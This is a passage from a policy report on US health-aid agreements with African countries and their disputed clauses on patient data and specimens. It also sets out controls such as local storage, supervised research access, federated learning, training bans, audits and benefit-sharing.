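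The United States also had reasons to return to negotiations. Since leaving the World Health Organization, it has needed other ways to learn of outbreaks early. Kenya's MOU, for example, sets a goal of detecting a dangerous outbreak within seven days and telling the United States within one day of detection. Only Zambia and Ghana can supply the same information about their own outbreaks. But the State Department had signed 32 MOUs by late April and 36 by October, so it could wait for any single country.

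| Country | US money over five years | Terms in dispute | Position on 8 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zimbabwe | $367 million offered | health data; samples with no guaranteed share of the products | refused; US programmes ended in September |
| Ghana | $109 million offered | medical records and pathogen data; use by US entities without approval; exemption from drug inspection | rejected in April; received a revised text, under review in October |
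| Zambia | $1 billion offered, $1.52 billion agreed | data and specimens for 25 years; link to minerals | signed on 8 October, with the specimen and patient-data clauses removed |
| Namibia | not known | reportedly some of the data and specimen clauses | US phasing out HIV funding, for reasons neither side has tied to data |
| Kenya | $1.63 billion agreed | public participation, privacy, parliament's role | signed in December 2025; High Court voided both agreements |

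### Zimbabwe's refusal and the Namibian case

In December 2025, a Zimbabwean government memo passed on President Emmerson Mnangagwa's order to stop all negotiation with the United States on a "clearly lop-sided" MOU that he thought undermined the country's sovereignty, according to Zawya, a business news site. The memo leaked in February. The US ambassador, Pamela Tremont, then confirmed that the talks were over and that the United States would start winding down its health assistance.

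The government's main complaint, voiced by its spokesman, Nick Mangwana, was that Zimbabwe would hand over data and biological resources for a long period with no guarantee of access to any vaccine, test or treatment developed from them. This is a fair reading of the model specimen-sharing agreement. Zimba notes that a partner country also has to pay for the products.

This kind of objection is partly about what the country would get in return, and a firmer promise of vaccines might have answered some of it. Zimbabwe's reported 2018 deal with CloudWalk also suggests that the country is not opposed in principle to exporting data.

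In September 2026 Tremont announced that the programmes would close at the end of the month. She said that the United States respected Zimbabwe's decision and that embassy staff were working with the health ministry on the handover. ZimLive's *US ends health programmes in Zimbabwe after government rejects MOU* (2026) reports her speech, in which she also said that more than 95 percent of people living with HIV were receiving treatment. She added that relations would now centre on trade and investment, and named artificial intelligence and mining among the promising fields.

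The offer Zimbabwe turned down was worth about $61 a year for each of its 1.2 million patients on US-supported treatment, although it would also have paid for other health work. ISS Africa asked in March whether a country in Zimbabwe's position could be so selective when so little other aid was available.

It is too early to judge the effect of the US aid withdrawal from Zimbabwe using health figures. *Health Crisis Looms For Zimbabwe Following US Withdrawal Of Aid* (Cullinan, 2026) begins with a 27-year-old man who died of malaria in March, soon after the ambassador announced the wind-down, but one death in a malaria season can't show that the withdrawal caused it. The number of patients still on treatment in late 2027 would be much better evidence.

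Namibia also objected to some of the same clauses, according to local media, and in September the United States said it would phase out its funding for HIV treatment and prevention there. As Zimba points out, neither government has publicly connected the two. In Zimbabwe, the ambassador herself said the programmes were ending because of the refusal. Without a similar statement, Namibia isn't evidence that countries lose aid for refusing data clauses, because the United States might have cut this funding anyway.

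### Ghana's rejection and the revised text

Ghana also refused, but its officials said they wanted a better deal. Talks began in November 2025. A source close to the talks told Reuters that they began normally but that American pressure grew towards the end (*Ghana rejects proposed US health aid deal, citing data concerns, source says*, 2026). Another source told AFP that the American negotiators had become hostile.

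The most detailed account of the disputed terms comes from Arnold Kavaarpuo, head of Ghana's Data Protection Commission, which took part in the negotiations. In the Associated Press article *Ghana becomes the latest African country to reject a US health deal*, he says the Americans asked for health datasets along with metadata, dashboards, reporting tools, data models and data dictionaries. A data dictionary explains what each field in a database means. An auditor would need parts of it, and so would a developer training a model on Ghanaian records, because the codes in an unfamiliar hospital system are hard to interpret without one.

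Up to ten American entities could have used the data, according to Kavaarpuo, and the United States would have notified Ghana of uses instead of asking for approval first. A source told DW that the deal would also have broken Ghana's data protection and public health laws and bypassed parliament, which must ratify such agreements.

President John Dramani Mahama told the Council on Foreign Relations in New York in September that the proposed MOU, which Ghanaians call the compact, asked for the country's "pathogen profile" and medical records. He said it also exempted medicines brought in under the programme from inspection by Ghana's Food and Drugs Authority. He called it humiliating and said his Cabinet had never rejected anything so quickly (Graphic Online's *US, Ghana health pact humiliating* (2026)).

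The US Embassy in Accra replied that it had sought only aggregated data without personal identifiers, as under PEPFAR. The Ghanaian Chronicle's *Beyond "Humiliating"* (2026), an opinion piece by Nana Attobrah Quaicoe, a Ghanaian with a background in state security, treats what data the US sought as the central factual dispute. Neither government has published the text, so outsiders cannot tell whether "medical records" meant patient files.

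The embassy's and the Ghanaians' accounts may be compatible. Kavaarpuo described an exception that allowed the identification of individuals when "deemed necessary". If the draft generally required data to be aggregated but had a loose exception, the embassy could have been describing the rule and the Ghanaians the exception. Uganda's signed agreement has the same structure, with three conditions on the exception. Ghana's draft seems to have had a vaguer test, and it matters a good deal who would have decided what was necessary.

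Ghana had less to lose by refusing than its neighbours. The United States spent $96 million on health there in 2024, and its offer of $109 million over five years came to $21.8 million a year, less than a quarter of that. Mahama said the loss of American aid had left a gap of $74 million a year in the health sector, which the government had already covered from its own budget. The offer would have filled less than a third of that gap.

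Ghana's own contribution under the deal is less clear. Kavaarpuo valued the whole package at around $300 million, which would leave Ghana to provide about $190 million, while Quaicoe cites sources who put Ghana's binding commitment at about $70 million. In either case, the government would have promised money to receive less than it had already replaced.

Two weeks after the New York speech, Mahama told a public meeting that the Americans "have come again" and were willing to change or remove the terms Ghana disliked, according to *US engaging Ghana to review rejected health compact agreement* (2026). By 20 October the health ministry was studying a revised memorandum that would then go to Cabinet.

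Ghana's health minister, Kwabena Mintah Akandoh, said he was under no pressure to sign. In *Gov't reviews revised US health financing proposal after initial rejection* (2026), he also argues that a deal limited to aggregated data still needs close examination. Ghana may therefore ask for more than the removal of patient records. The revised text could still fail, but the United States did reopen its offer after giving Ghana a final date to accept it.

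### How Zambia removed the clauses

Zambia had been due to sign a health deal with the United States in December 2025. Cullinan reports that the United States announced a plan that month to release a large package of grants in exchange for cooperation in mining and reforms to business rules. Zambia is Africa's second-largest copper producer and also has lithium and cobalt. In February its government said that part of the health proposal did not match the country's interests. According to DW, the United States was then offering $1 billion over five years, less than half of what Zambia had received before Trump took office. It wanted Zambia to spend an additional $340 million on health and to provide biological and specimen data for 25 years.

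In March the *New York Times* reported on a leaked memo to Rubio from the State Department's Africa bureau. Officials there argued that the United States would get what it wanted only by showing it was willing to "publicly take support away from Zambia on a massive scale". Mike Reid, PEPFAR's chief science officer, resigned in protest at tying life-saving aid to unrelated commercial or strategic aims. The memo is the clearest evidence from any of these negotiations that officials considered using patients' dependence on aid as leverage, though the aim was to secure minerals, not data.

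In May Zambia's foreign minister, Mulambo Haimbe, called the data terms a violation of privacy and accused the United States of linking the health funding to minerals. Michael Gonzales, the US ambassador at the time, denied the link (Al Mouahidi, 2026, *Zambia secures $1.5bn US health funding after revising data-sharing terms*). His denial is hard to reconcile with the US government's announcement in December.

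Health Minister Roma Chilengi later said that no draft of the health MOU had mentioned minerals. Haimbe described two agreements, one on health and one on critical minerals, which Zambia insisted on separating. Both accounts may be true, because negotiators can delay one deal until another is agreed without writing the connection into either.

The United States and Zambia signed the health MOU in Lusaka on 8 October 2026. Two days earlier, Chilengi had announced a plan worth $3.6 billion, but the State Department gives a total of $2.49 billion, with $1.52 billion from the United States and $975 million from Zambia (allAfrica, *U.S. and Zambia Sign Global Health Partnership*, 2026). Neither government has explained the difference, though some of it may be because the State Department counts only new Zambian spending.

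Chilengi said the signed text does not require sending specimens, and that the negotiators had removed the clauses on individual health data. *US, Zambia sign $2.49B health financing pact* (Zimba, 2026) also reports that the two sides agreed to remove those clauses. Zambia will share only the information needed to monitor and evaluate the programmes the agreement funds.

These descriptions come from officials, and only an earlier draft of the MOU has leaked. The United States will still pay to expand electronic medical records and connect the data systems for HIV, tuberculosis, malaria and outbreaks. If Zambia's version kept the template's audit clauses, some American officials will still see individual patients' entries but will have no standing right to request them for other purposes.

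Over the ten months, Zambia's promised new spending rose from $340 million to $975 million, while the American contribution rose from $1 billion to $1.52 billion. Zambia's share of the total went from about 25 percent to 39 percent. Nothing indicates that Zambia traded the extra spending for the removal of the clauses, and the earlier figures may have counted spending differently. Still, a government that gets better data terms may have to pay more for its own health service.

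Motsoeneng (2026) points out in *Zambia agrees health deal with US after resolving dispute* that Zambia got better terms than its neighbours and still has a minerals deal to settle with Washington. Its copper may explain why the United States gave way. Washington has pressed the same link elsewhere, in two health deals, with the Democratic Republic of Congo and Guinea, that ISS Africa describes as conditional on minerals agreements. Zambia refused to let the health money wait for the minerals talks but kept those talks open, so the United States still had something to gain from good relations. How well Zambia does out of the health agreement therefore depends partly on what it concedes on mining.

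### The Kenyan case, December 2025 to December 2026

Kenya's government accepted the terms, but citizens and civil society groups challenged them in court. Several petitions reached the High Court within weeks of the signing on 4 December 2025. A consumer protection group filed one, and the activist Okiya Omtatah and the Katiba Institute, which works on Kenya's constitution, opposed the deal in another. Omtatah argued that the framework threatened privacy and bypassed parliament, which he said should approve an agreement that commits public money. He also cited the constitution's rules on public finance and on the powers of county governments, which run most Kenyan health services.

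In December, the High Court issued conservatory orders that stopped the government from carrying out the framework until the court could hear the case. Such orders preserve the existing position without deciding who is right. The government went to the Court of Appeal, which lifted the 19 December orders on 12 May 2026 and gave its reasons in October.

allAfrica's *Court of Appeal Clears Kenya-U.S. Health Deal for Implementation Pending Appeal* (2026) reports how the three judges reached their decision. They asked whether the government had an arguable appeal, and found that it did, because the High Court had heard the application on a day set aside for directions. They then asked whether the appeal would become pointless if the orders stayed in place. They thought it might, since money for the programme could go elsewhere and leave no framework to save.

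Finally, the judges weighed the public interest. The government told them that the programmes served about 1.4 million Kenyans and that interrupting HIV and tuberculosis treatment could lead to drug resistance. The judges accepted that some patients risked dying, "which is an irreversible consequence". Omtatah and the Katiba Institute answered that convenience was no reason to set the constitution aside, and that the government had already raised its own health spending to cover shortfalls.

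The judges' concern for patients is the most serious argument against suspending such a deal. Zimbabwe's experience since then supports it, because the United States ended its programmes there once it had no agreement. But harm from disclosure is irreversible too, since a Kenyan court would struggle to get a file held in the United States deleted, let alone a model trained on it.

In principle, the judges could have blocked the data transfer and still allowed the supply of medicines, if the orders before them permitted it. That would have protected both groups only if the United States had kept paying, and its template allows it to change the aid if data is not shared.

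The Court of Appeal said it had not decided whether the framework was constitutional. It left questions about privacy, public finance, and the roles of the counties and parliament to the High Court. It also noted that no court had yet declared the framework unconstitutional.

On 8 December 2026 Justice Patricia Nyaundi of the High Court of Kenya ruled on two consolidated petitions and declared both the health cooperation framework with the United States and the data-sharing agreement void with immediate effect. This is according to *High Court of Kenya Declares the Kenya – USA Health Cooperation Framework … Unconstitutional* (2026) by KELIN, a Kenyan group that campaigns and litigates on health rights.

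The judge based the ruling on process, holding that the way the government had concluded the agreements breached Article 10 of Kenya's constitution, which binds the government to national values including public participation, transparency and accountability. The judge also held that the government could not commit Kenyans to the agreements without meaningful public participation. Channel Africa, in *Kenyan court declares $1.6 bln US health pact unconstitutional* (2026), also reports that the framework was struck down under Article 10.

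Neither account mentions a ruling on whether the terms violate the right to privacy, which Article 31 protects. As far as these first accounts show, the court decided how the government must make such an agreement, not which data it may share. After a ruling on participation, the government could publish the same text, hold hearings and sign again, whereas a ruling on privacy would have established which clauses it could never accept.

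According to KELIN, the judge accepted that the framework was not a treaty but called it a binding bilateral agreement. Paragraph 19 states that the framework has no legal force. If the full judgment confirms KELIN's account, a Kenyan government can't avoid constitutional scrutiny by calling a deal a memorandum. The judge's description doesn't bind the United States, which can still treat the document as a statement of intent.

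The attorney general and the data protection commissioner asked the court to suspend its judgment for 30 days, but the judge refused. The commissioner joined the request even though his office is the deal's main domestic safeguard. Under the framework, it has to agree before Kenya hands over audit information.

KELIN's account, published the same day, mentions no appeal. The government can still appeal and ask the Court of Appeal to suspend the judgment, as it did with the earlier orders. That would be harder than in May, because the appeal judges had relied partly on the absence of any finding that the framework was unconstitutional, though their concern for patients would be as strong as before.

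In the meantime, the agreement that let American officials into Kenyan systems has no legal effect in Kenya. The judgment can't undo any earlier access, and it came almost seven months after the Court of Appeal lifted the December orders.

The effect on US funding is uncertain because the court has no power over American spending. The United States could keep paying while Kenya appeals or consults the public. It could also treat Kenya as a country without an MOU, as it did Zimbabwe. That would be a much larger step, since Kenya was the first country to sign under the strategy and President William Ruto had personally assured Kenyans that the deal would protect their data.

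### Nigeria's lawsuit

Nigeria's agreement has also drawn a lawsuit. The dispute is about more than data, because the United States has committed to supporting mainly Christian healthcare providers, and activists told the Associated Press that such deals limit who gets help. Nigeria had already negotiated better terms than most on data and specimens.

The public participation argument that won in Nairobi would be difficult to repeat in a Nigerian court. Nigeria's constitution also mentions the people's participation in government, but in a chapter of policy principles that another section largely stops judges from enforcing. Under the constitution, a treaty has force in Nigerian law only once the National Assembly has enacted it. That rule would help a citizen who wanted to stop officials from relying on the MOU as if it were law, but it would help less against an MOU that claims no legal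 force, which the executive can carry out under its ordinary powers. A Nigerian claimant would probably do better to rely on privacy and data protection law, since the first accounts of the Kenyan judgment leave those questions open.

### The American defence

US officials make a reasonable case for setting conditions. The United States has no duty to fund another country's clinics, and taxpayers can expect proof that the money works. ISS Africa criticizes the strategy but accepts that some of its aims are old and worthwhile, such as getting governments to match donors' money and eventually pay for their own health systems. Mich Coker, who signed the Zambian MOU for the United States, said that helping Zambia detect outbreaks quickly protects both Americans and Zambians. The US embassy in Accra pointed out that the United States had put $2.2 billion into Ghana's health sector since 2012.

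The United States can account for its money and get early warning of epidemics without all the access it first asked for. Accounting takes reliable totals and some auditing. Early warning takes fast reports and sometimes samples, but not 25 years of access to a general medical records system. The Zambian agreement is awkward for the American position. If Zambian officials describe it correctly, the State Department was willing to spend $1.52 billion with data sharing limited to monitoring and no promise of specimens. In that case, either the broader clauses were not essential to the health programmes, or the United States gave up something it considered important in order to keep Zambia's goodwill.

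American officials could argue that Zambia is an exception because they plan to spend more than $13 million there on detecting and responding to infectious diseases, and might expect to get outbreak information through that work without a clause. That would be a sensible argument about disease surveillance, but it would not explain why Ghana's draft needed to let ten American entities use health data without asking permission.

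### Which tactics changed the text

Bargaining before signing has been the easiest way to change the terms. Uganda and Kenya both improved on the template's data terms this way without losing the offer. Almost any government can do this, even one that depends heavily on the aid. But the bargaining mostly shortened the period of access and added conditions to it, and American officials still got their logins.

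Refusing to sign while continuing to negotiate produced the largest change. Zambia removed whole clauses this way, but it went ten months without an agreement and ended up with much higher health spending of its own. Not every country can copy this, because Zambia had copper that Washington wanted and its officials had to accept the risk that the United States would carry out the threat in the leaked memo. Ghana is a better test for other countries, since it has no minerals deal of comparable importance in play and relied on being able to do without the money. If its revised text also drops the data terms, a government that can replace the aid from its own budget may not need a resource like copper as leverage.

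Breaking off talks kept Zimbabwe's records and samples in the country but did not change the text of the deal. The country lost $367 million in planned aid, and patients could lose their treatment if the government's assurances prove wrong. A state can choose this only if it can buy antiretroviral drugs itself or if its leaders are willing to let patients bear the risk. Outsiders will find it hard to tell which is true until they see whether the drugs run short.

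Citizens can still sue after their government has signed an agreement. They need judges who will rule against the executive, enforceable constitutional provisions on participation or privacy, and groups able to pay for a year of hearings. Kenya has all of these. The Kenyan suit has so far voided an agreement but has not changed any of its terms, and the government could repeat the process with more consultation.

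Losing in court can also help a government negotiate. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that a negotiator constrained by his own institutions can often get better terms, because the other side knows he cannot concede. Kenyan officials can now tell the United States that the courts may block a deal that fails to persuade the Kenyan public. They could also ask for the terms Zambia later got, which were not on offer when Kenya signed.

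## Controls on use: local storage, supervised access and benefit-sharing

A government that renegotiates a deal needs specific terms to ask for. If it doesn't want to refuse access, it can keep the records on servers at home, let outsiders work on them under supervision, or limit by contract how outsiders use them. It can also ask for something in return, such as money, medicines or training for its researchers. These controls address different risks, and a country can combine them.

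### Storage at home

Munga and Mosero describe two Kenyan data localisation laws that cover health records. The Data Protection Act of 2019 treats health data as sensitive and lets it leave the country only with sufficient safeguards, usually under the data protection commissioner's oversight. Regulations require healthcare data to stay on Kenyan servers unless a reciprocal agreement with the other country provides those safeguards. The Digital Health Act of 2023 also requires storage in Kenya, with narrow exceptions, such as health tourism, that do not appear to cover routine sharing with the United States.

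The main advantage of a server in Nairobi is that a Kenyan court can send an inspector to read its access logs or switch it off. An Indonesian court would struggle to get a platform's records from Virginia. But local storage doesn't stop remote access. An American official with a login can open a Kenyan record from Washington, and can copy it if the account allows exports. European regulators count remote access from abroad as a transfer, and a localisation law needs a similar rule if it is to restrict remote access as well as storage.

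Storage is cheap. Half a billion clinic visits at two kilobytes each come to one terabyte, which fits on a single disk. If one visit in ten produced a ten-megabyte X-ray, the total would be about 500 terabytes, a modest amount for a data centre. The larger costs are reliable power, a second site for backups and security staff. Local storage does not benefit patients if the local centre is easier to hack. *Anticipatory Data Governance in the Age of AI* (Zable and Verhulst, 2026) reports the views of nineteen data-policy specialists, who cited unstable power grids and weak cybersecurity as basic obstacles in many countries.

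The US State Department argued in a February 2026 cable that data localisation raises costs, adds compliance burdens and could hinder AI services. The cable told diplomats to oppose localisation laws, according to CADE Project's *US diplomats instructed to oppose foreign data sovereignty laws*, so the argument is a negotiating position rather than a measurement. An analysis for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, notes that American cloud companies benefit from unrestricted data flows, but also acknowledges that many governments use control over data to entrench surveillance. That concern is fair in Zimbabwe, where the state is linking surveillance data to its new national data centre.

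Moving data home later can be slow, even for a rich country. France has kept its national health data platform on Microsoft's cloud since 2019. Guardans (2026) recounts in *Are We Ready?* that the government promised in 2020 to move the platform off it and became legally required to use sovereign infrastructure in May 2024. The platform was still there in February 2026, when an expert mission had just concluded that a direct move was technically feasible.

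### The CLOUD Act and the Ghanaian minister's warning

Local storage protects data less if an American company runs the server. Under the CLOUD Act, which Congress passed in March 2018, communication and cloud providers subject to US jurisdiction must disclose customer data in their "possession, custody, or control" in response to a valid order, whether the data are inside or outside the United States (govinfo, *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records*).

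The law settled a dispute that began when Microsoft refused to hand over data stored in Ireland for a drugs investigation. In 2016 an appeals court ruled that the statute did not cover that data. Congress changed the statute while the case was before the Supreme Court, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019). The department adds that many other countries, including France, Brazil and the United Kingdom, claim similar powers. Choosing a French cloud provider instead of an American one may therefore only change which foreign government can demand the data.

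Samuel Nartey George, Ghana's communications minister, said at a forum on 21 October 2026 that he had argued with Google and Amazon Web Services over contracts that promise customers sovereignty over their data, which he called "a mirage that is sold to many African companies". According to *Let’s think about how we sign these agreements* (2026), he believes the CLOUD Act could override such promises, and he linked the risk to Ghana's health records.

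A contract with Amazon can't cancel a duty under American law. The CLOUD Act gives a provider the right to ask a court to quash some orders that conflict with a foreign country's law, but only if that country has a CLOUD Act agreement with the United States. Ghana would need to conclude one.

The CLOUD Act is still a poor tool for collecting training data. To read the contents of an account, investigators need a warrant from a judge who finds probable cause that it contains evidence of a specific crime. The warrant must describe the data in detail, so a prosecutor couldn't lawfully use one to collect a whole country's patient histories. Investigators can get some other records more easily. A login under a health agreement allows much broader collection, because it gives standing access without a judge's approval. The Justice Department's paper also describes an outright ban on bulk collection,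 but the ban applies to orders that foreign governments send to American companies under CLOUD Act agreements.

A ministry can reduce the risk by encrypting its records and keeping the only key, so that the provider cannot hand over anything readable. In October Microsoft introduced tools that give customers more control over keys and can run disconnected from its cloud, as Singal (2026) reports in *Microsoft expands sovereign cloud offerings as data control concerns grow*. It is also letting partners in the EU oversee its engineers' access, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Microsoft adds EU access oversight and offline AI to its sovereign cloud*. But software usually has to decrypt records to analyse them, so encryption protects archived records better than records being used to train a model.

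Governments that favour non-American hosting can expect US objections. In a memo on 23 November, Rubio told US diplomats to defend the CLOUD Act and gave them until 19 December to raise it with their counterparts. EconoTimes' *Rubio Memo Tells Diplomats To Challenge Foreign CLOUD Act Objections* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report, adds that the memo cited French and proposed EU cloud rules and debates in Malaysia. Rubio argued that concerns about US access were supporting policies that could disadvantage American companies.

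### One request to a secure research environment

In a secure research environment, the researcher's program goes to the data, and only checked results leave. Researchers trained England's Foresight model in one. Suppose an American company wants to know whether its model for spotting tuberculosis on chest X-rays works in Uganda. Its request might go as follows:

1. The company applies to the health ministry, naming its staff, the question and the results it wants to take out.
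2. A committee that includes the data protection office approves, narrows or rejects the request.
3. Ministry staff select 5,000 X-rays, 500 of them from patients with laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis. They remove names and ID numbers and put the images on a machine with no internet connection.
4. The company tests its code on invented records and submits it. Staff check what the code does before running it on the real images.
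5. The model finds 430 of the 500 cases. The program produces a table with the overall result and a row for each of 30 districts.
6. A member of staff checks the table for anything that could identify a patient. One district had only four cases, so the checker removes its row. The checker also removes a second district's row, because otherwise anyone could subtract the other 29 from the total.
7. The company receives the table, and the ministry deletes the extract.

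The company learns that its model catches 86 percent of cases, plus or minus about three points, which is enough to decide whether the model is worth selling in Uganda. The company takes away no patient records, so it can't reuse them or link them to another database. American officials could check a clinic's figures in the same way.

Supervised access is weaker when the company wants to train a model, because staff can check a table of results but can't read a file of model weights. The ministry could keep the model inside its secure system and let the company send it questions, but it would then have to pay for the computing or accept computing from a supplier. The supplier's engineers may have the same administrator access that raised concerns about Huawei in Zimbabwe. Checking also takes trained staff and time, and a ministry short of both may find it easier to send the company a copy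 of the data.

### Training together without moving records

Federated learning lets several countries train one model while each keeps its own records. For example, a regional health agency could send the same starting model to the health ministries of Uganda, Kenya and Rwanda. Each ministry would train it on local patient records and return only the changed weights. The agency would average them, counting each country in proportion to its number of patients, and send the result back for another round.

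If Uganda trains on 2 million patients and ends with 0.30 for a particular weight, Kenya on 3 million with 0.40, and Rwanda on 1 million with 0.50, the new weight is:

(2 × 0.30 + 3 × 0.40 + 1 × 0.50) ÷ 6 ≈ 0.38

The updates can still reveal records. A simple model might estimate a patient's risk as a constant plus a weighted sum of measurements. When it trains on one patient, the constant changes in proportion to the model's error, and the weight for blood pressure changes in proportion to that error times the patient's blood pressure. If the constant changes by 0.02 and the weight by 2.8, anyone who receives the update can divide 2.8 by 0.02 to learn that the patient's blood pressure was 140. Records are harder to recover from larger models' updates, but in 2019 Ligeng Zhu, Zhijian Liu and Song Han, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reconstructed training images and text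 from such updates.

A model update based on thousands of patients makes any one patient's data harder to pick out. The ministries can also add secret random numbers that cancel out in the total, so the coordinator sees only the sum. With only three countries, though, Kenya and Rwanda could together subtract their own updates from the total and recover Uganda's. A stronger protection, differential privacy, caps each patient's influence and adds noise that doesn't cancel, but it makes the model less accurate, especially for rare diseases.

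Federated learning also does little to protect the commercial value of the records, because a company that acts as coordinator gets a model trained on every patient's records, which may be the only reason it wanted them.

### Purpose limits, training bans and audits

Once data have left the country, the main control on their use is a contract. Contracts usually limit the purposes for which the data can be used, but Kenya's purpose limit would plausibly let a contractor train a decision-support tool. A specific ban on training closes that gap, provided it also covers fine-tuning, testing and synthetic data. If synthetic data were left out, a company could generate artificial patient records from the real ones and train on those. Delphi-2M lost very little accuracy when trained this way.

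Munga and Mosero find no binding limits in Kenya's agreement on reusing the data, passing them on or combining them with other datasets. Maleche and his colleagues find a purpose limit in the data-sharing agreement, so they and Munga and Mosero probably disagree about whether that limit is binding.

Enforcing a ban requires evidence that someone broke it. Zable and Verhulst note that data become hard to trace, audit or contest once they are used in training. The standard test, membership inference, scores how much better a model predicts a record than would be expected if it hadn't trained on it. The test can't reliably show that one patient's record was used, because the model may have trained on a similar patient's record. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) concludes that a high score is not valid proof that a model trained on a particular record.

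Testing whether a model was trained on a whole collection works better than testing for single records. For models that generate audio, *Membership and Dataset Inference Attacks on Large Audio Generative Models* (2025) found tests of single recordings unreliable, but combining their weak signals gave significant evidence even for fairly small collections. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) proposes the first whole-collection test for general-purpose models trained on many tables of data, the form in which ministries hold most of their records.

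A ministry could make it easier to detect whether a model was trained on its data by adding invented patients to the file it shares. It would invent 200 patients with unusual histories, put 100 in the file, withhold the other 100, and pair the two groups at random. If a model was not trained on the file, it should rate the planted patient as more familiar than the withheld one in about half of the 100 pairs. The chance of it doing so in 70 or more pairs is about 1 in 25,000. The ministry would need the right to query the model, and a negative result would prove little, since the developer may have removed the unusual records. The method also can't be used when the developer gets a login to a live system, where invented patients could confuse doctors.

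### Why deletion is hard after training

A model keeps what it learned from a file after the file is deleted, so the surest remedy is to retrain it without the data. In *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) call retraining the gold standard but say it is often too expensive or practically impossible.

Developers have therefore looked for shortcuts, known as machine unlearning. The task is hardest when the developer has only the model and the records it must forget. Suppose a simple model flags anyone whose test reading is at least as high as the lowest reading among sick patients. In one clinic the sick patients had readings of 40, 55 and 90, and in another 40, 80 and 90, so both clinics' models consist of the number 40. If the patient with the reading of 40 in either clinic asks for deletion, the first clinic's model should become 55 and the second's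 80, but a developer who has only the number 40 and the request can't tell which of the two is correct.

Radić and colleagues prove that the same problem makes several standard learning methods fail. A model can avoid it by storing more about its training data, but this makes the model a greater privacy risk. The proofs cover simple models, and shortcuts for large ones work only in some settings.

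Even full retraining may not achieve what a ministry wants, because deleted examples can keep some influence when similar ones remain in the training data (Xu and Zhang, *Forgetting Similar Samples*, 2026). If Uganda withdrew its HIV records and the developer still had Kenya's, the retrained model might lose very little. Deletion can also expose other patients' data. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (2026) shows that for some tasks, an attacker who controls a few of the people requesting deletion could reconstruct nearly all the training data.

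A contract can require the developer to save a copy of its model before training on a ministry's data, and to go back to that copy if the agreement ends. The alternative is to delete the whole model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo app company Everalbum delete face recognition models it had built with users' pictures.

### Approval for each release

Kenya says it uses a simpler control, sharing outbreak data on request with its regulators' approval. Ouma Oluga of the health ministry told Devex in December 2025 that the Americans had really wanted a specimen-sharing agreement, and that Kenya had answered, "Wait a minute, we will not do it." The High Court has since voided the deal, and no public record shows how often Kenya shared data this way.

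Case-by-case approval prevents standing access and creates a record of who asked for what and why, but it is slow. Kenya's framework set a goal of notifying the United States of a dangerous outbreak within a day, and a regulator who takes a week would either miss that target or come under pressure to approve everything. A ministry could approve a short list of fields in advance, such as the date, place and number of cases, and review requests for anything more. The ministry would still need a contract to control what happens to the data after release.

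### Royalties, products or computing time

Benefit-sharing gives the provider of data or samples part of what others make from them. A country can ask for a royalty, a guaranteed supply of the product, or computing time and training for its own researchers.

A royalty could pay the most if the product succeeds. A 2 percent royalty on a diagnostic tool with sales of $50 million a year would pay the country $1 million a year. But if only one such tool in ten reached the market, the expected payment would be $100,000 a year, and it might not start for five years. The company could also argue that most of the tool came from other countries' data.

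Guaranteed supply suits pathogen samples, because in an epidemic a country may be unable to buy a vaccine that richer countries have already reserved. The value of the guarantee depends on its wording. The American specimen agreements put US domestic need first and cover only products made "primarily" from the supplying country's samples. The World Health Organization's talks on pathogen sharing concern the same problem. A supply guarantee is worth much less for patient records, which may lead to software or to no product at all.

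Computing time and training can start as soon as access does, whether or not a product follows. At $2 an hour, $200,000 would pay for 100,000 hours on an AI chip, or about eleven chips running all year. That is plenty for models the size of Delphi-2M. The computing time would also reduce dependence on foreign funders, who provide about 74 percent of Kenya's research money, according to Omelo in *Inside the fight to reclaim Africa's data and knowledge*. But credit on one company's cloud can tie researchers to that company.

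Computing time and a fixed fee are probably the better bargain for patient records, since neither requires anyone to prove which data produced which product. *Africa's data must benefit its people, not foreign tech firms* (2026) reports that George has called for African countries to negotiate collectively over technology. Collective negotiation would help countries secure any of these benefits, because a company can otherwise go to whichever neighbour asks for least.

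### A clause that a ministry could enforce

Many data clauses fail because the ministry can't prove a breach or has nobody it can sue. It could address both problems by making each company sign a contract directly with the ministry before it receives a login. With illustrative figures, the core of such a contract might read:

> 1. The Company shall use the Data only for the project in Schedule A. It shall not use the Data, or anything derived from them, to train, fine-tune or test an AI model unless the Ministry has approved that model in writing.
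> 2. The Company shall keep a log of the data used to train each of its health models. Within 14 days of a request, it shall give an independent auditor the log and the means to query the model.
> 3. If the auditor finds evidence of unapproved training that meets the statistical standard in Schedule B, the Company must prove that no such training took place.
> 4. If it cannot, the Company shall delete the model and all models derived from it within 60 days, and the Ministry may take $2 million from the Company's deposit.
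> 5. For each year of access, the Company shall pay $200,000 for computing time and fund four research posts at institutions the Ministry chooses.
> 6. Ugandan law governs this contract. Arbitrators sitting in Kampala shall decide disputes. Clauses 1 to 4 and 6 continue after access ends.

The planted patient records could supply the evidence for clause 3, which then shifts the burden of proof to the party that has the training logs. The deposit helps because the ministry already controls the money when a dispute begins. Its size needs a justification, since common-law courts can refuse to enforce a payment out of proportion to the interest it protects. Arbitration helps because Uganda and the United States have both joined the New York Convention of 1958, so American courts would generally enforce an award against the company's American assets.

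A contract like this depends on the company wanting the data enough to sign. It also wouldn't bind the US government, which is unlikely to accept a deposit or Ugandan arbitrators. The ministry's practical remedy against a government is to suspend its logins, which could put aid at risk under the health agreements.

### African law and institutions

Most African countries, though not Liberia, now have a general data protection law, typically with limits on transfers abroad and a regulator to apply them. The rules differ between countries. *Africa Has The Science. Now It Needs To Govern Its Health Data* (2026), an opinion article, argues that these differences make cross-border research harder and leave it unclear how countries share in the benefits.

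The African Union's main treaty on the subject is the Malabo Convention of 2014, which covers cybersecurity and personal data. It bars transfers to countries outside the Union that lack adequate protection, unless the national data protection authority authorises them. The convention entered into force in June 2023, a month after it received the last of the 15 ratifications it needed, and it binds only the states that have ratified it. The Union's Data Policy Framework of 2022 is guidance for governments writing their own rules, and citizens can't sue under it.

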